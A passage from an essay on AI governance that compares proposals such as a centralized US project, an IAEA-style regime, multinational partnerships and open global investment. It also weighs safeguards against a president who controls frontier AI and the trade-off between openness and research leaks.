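Instead of restraining many projects, governments could combine them into one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under US government control. According to a RAND report it cites, stopping determined states from stealing models may be impossible without government help. That is a good reason for the government to guard data centres, but not for it to run the project. If it did, it would both possess the AI and have the power to approve it.

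*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training runs. An international agency would monitor each country's regulation, and countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. Allied governments would have more say than they would in an American project, but the United States would still lead the partnership, and countries outside the partnership would depend on its members for chips.

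*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers" to protect their sovereignty and democratic values. By its estimate, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. The partnership would make it harder for one country to dominate all the others, but would also add another competitor at the frontier and could make a race worse.

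Nick Bostrom's 2025 "Open Global Investment" model keeps AI development in private companies but lets people and governments around the world buy shares in them. This would spread the profits widely and give foreigners some influence through ordinary corporate law. The model doesn't slow development by itself, and the extra money could speed it up. Shareholders' voting power would also depend on how much they can afford to invest.

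In all of these projects, where the machines are matters more than who owns them. If a president sends soldiers to a data centre in his own country, foreign shareholders can sue or impose sanctions, but they can't make the soldiers leave. Seizing control of the model would be harder if the partners built data centres in several countries and each held part of the key needed to run it. Giving each partner government a complete copy would also stop one of them from monopolising the model, but every leader could then use it against his own citizens.

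The table applies the four tests to the main designs, as their supporters describe them.

| Design | Slows dangerous development? | Who can switch it on or off? | Binds the state's own projects? | Can it be ended or appealed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls and customer checks | Mostly abroad | The government | No | Easy to end, hard to appeal |
| Minimum compute shares | Yes, to perhaps a third of full speed | Whoever sets the shares | Only if the law names them | Appeals can rely on measurements |
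| Monthly risk cap | Yes, if assessors are competent | Assessors and whoever appoints them | Only if the law names them | Appeals turn on expert judgement |
| Plan A | Yes | The United States and China | Yes, if inspectors find them | Either country can leave; citizens rely on their own courts |
| Buterin's switch | Yes, for one or two years | Any one of three bodies can stop the chips | Yes, unless the state has exempt chips | Ends when all three sign; no individual appeals |
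| Multinational project | Not by itself | The partners, and in practice the host | It may be a state project | Depends on the founding agreement |

### Safeguards against a determined president

Most of these designs would need further safeguards inside each country. Dean Ball doubts that written limits would be enough, because people could lose power even if elections continued. He proposes a balance of power in which no person or small group can dominate the rest, rather than maximum decentralisation.

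Leicht applies similar reasoning to security policy and expects governments to take control of frontier AI whatever its builders want. When officials ask whether someone could steal a model or get around its safeguards, companies can only offer probabilities, which won't satisfy an intelligence agency. He also thinks the control could last, since a government with the best AI could use it to watch everyone else's chips and stay ahead.

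Leicht therefore wants security measures that divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations. This is more realistic than hoping officials will stay out of AI, given how involved they already were in 2026. But the first division is a weak check on a president and matters less than the other two, because both kinds of agency answer to him.

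Carlsmith relies on a separation between approving models and controlling them, which is lost if the approving office collects copies of companies' models. Inspectors could prevent that by testing models on the companies' machines without keeping copies. A president could still pressure a company directly, so the law should also protect engineers who refuse to comply.

**Several independent overseers.** Carlsmith also suggests spreading oversight across several bodies. Suppose three bodies each have a 30% chance of missing an abuse. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance that the president controls all three, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 22%. Adding a fourth body that he appoints would hardly help. Letting the legislature, the courts and the opposition each choose one would be better.

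**Expiry dates.** A president with loyal legislators could get around expiry dates, as Hungary's government did. Lawmakers could make this harder by making exemptions expire much sooner than the limits. If the limit on training lasted two years but a ministry's exemption lasted 90 days, the president would need frequent votes to keep his advantage. Without those votes, the ministry would face the same limit as everyone else.

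**Court review.** A right of appeal is of little use if the official never decides. Automatic approval after a deadline could let a dangerous model through, while automatic refusal would let officials block a company by delaying. One compromise is to send overdue cases to a judge with technical experts and let the company keep running its approved models in the meantime. A president who ignored the judge would at least be openly breaking the law, at a time when he may still need human officials to obey him.

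**AI for the legislature.** A committee whose staff read documents without AI can't keep up with a ministry that writes thousands a day. Legislators and courts would need their own models, about as capable as the ministry's, on machines the executive doesn't control. Plan A proposes a related limit on the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell. The president could still withhold the data that legislators' AI needed, and a legislature run by his party might not ask for it.

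Governments could publish the licensing criteria, the instructions they give their AI, and a list of exemptions with only the sensitive details removed. Ball's idea of tying high-stakes AI actions to a responsible human would also help if it applied to the state. An official whose name was on an AI-drafted arrest order would have a reason to read it. A president could classify the instructions, so a court should have to approve each decision to keep something secret.

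These safeguards would work, if at all, by exposing abuse while a president still depended on people who could refuse his orders. None of them would physically stop a president who already commanded AI soldiers.

### When sharing power makes the world less safe

Openness also helps people who are cheating. Carlsmith points out that methods shared with international inspectors could reach secret projects and shorten the time a pause can safely last. *AI 2040 transparency plan* roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under full openness, 47% if researchers could leave a secure site but officials censored its reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside without outside communication.

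The table combines these estimates with the earlier arithmetic on catching up. It shows how long a secret project with 1% of the leaders' compute would need to reach the level where the leaders stopped, if it relied entirely on leaked improvements from approved research. The calculation treats each percentage as a share of the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale. If the project also made discoveries of its own, it would catch up sooner in every case.

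| Share of progress that leaks | Approved research cuts compute needs threefold a year | Approved research cuts them 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (full openness) | 6 years | 17 years |
| 47% (censored reports) | 9 years | 24 years |
| 14% (sealed site) | 30 years | 81 years |

Slowing research helps more than censoring it. Full openness with slow progress gives the world 17 years, while censorship with fast progress gives it nine. This supports the plan's main answer to leaks, which is to prevent many of the discoveries. But preventing discoveries puts officials back in charge of what scientists may study, which restores the discretion that openness was supposed to check.

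A sealed site would protect secrets best, but it would also be a good place to plan a coup, because only a few people would know how the country's most capable AI worked and nobody outside could examine it. *AI 2040 transparency plan* favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. Someone who expects dangerous AI to need only a few hundred chips could reasonably prefer secrecy.

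Open-weight models raise the same conflict more sharply. They would let a newspaper or an opposition party use AI that no government could switch off, but users can also train away the safeguards. When a commenter warned that allowing advanced open-weight models would lead to terrorists engineering pandemics, a Plan A author agreed that it probably would eventually, and hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes. That is a large risk for the sake of privacy, and governments couldn't withdraw the models once they were released. A safer compromise would be to allow open weights up to a level that independent testers had found safe, and to give citizens private access to stronger models through companies in several countries. A president could still pressure companies in his own country but would have much less influence over those abroad.
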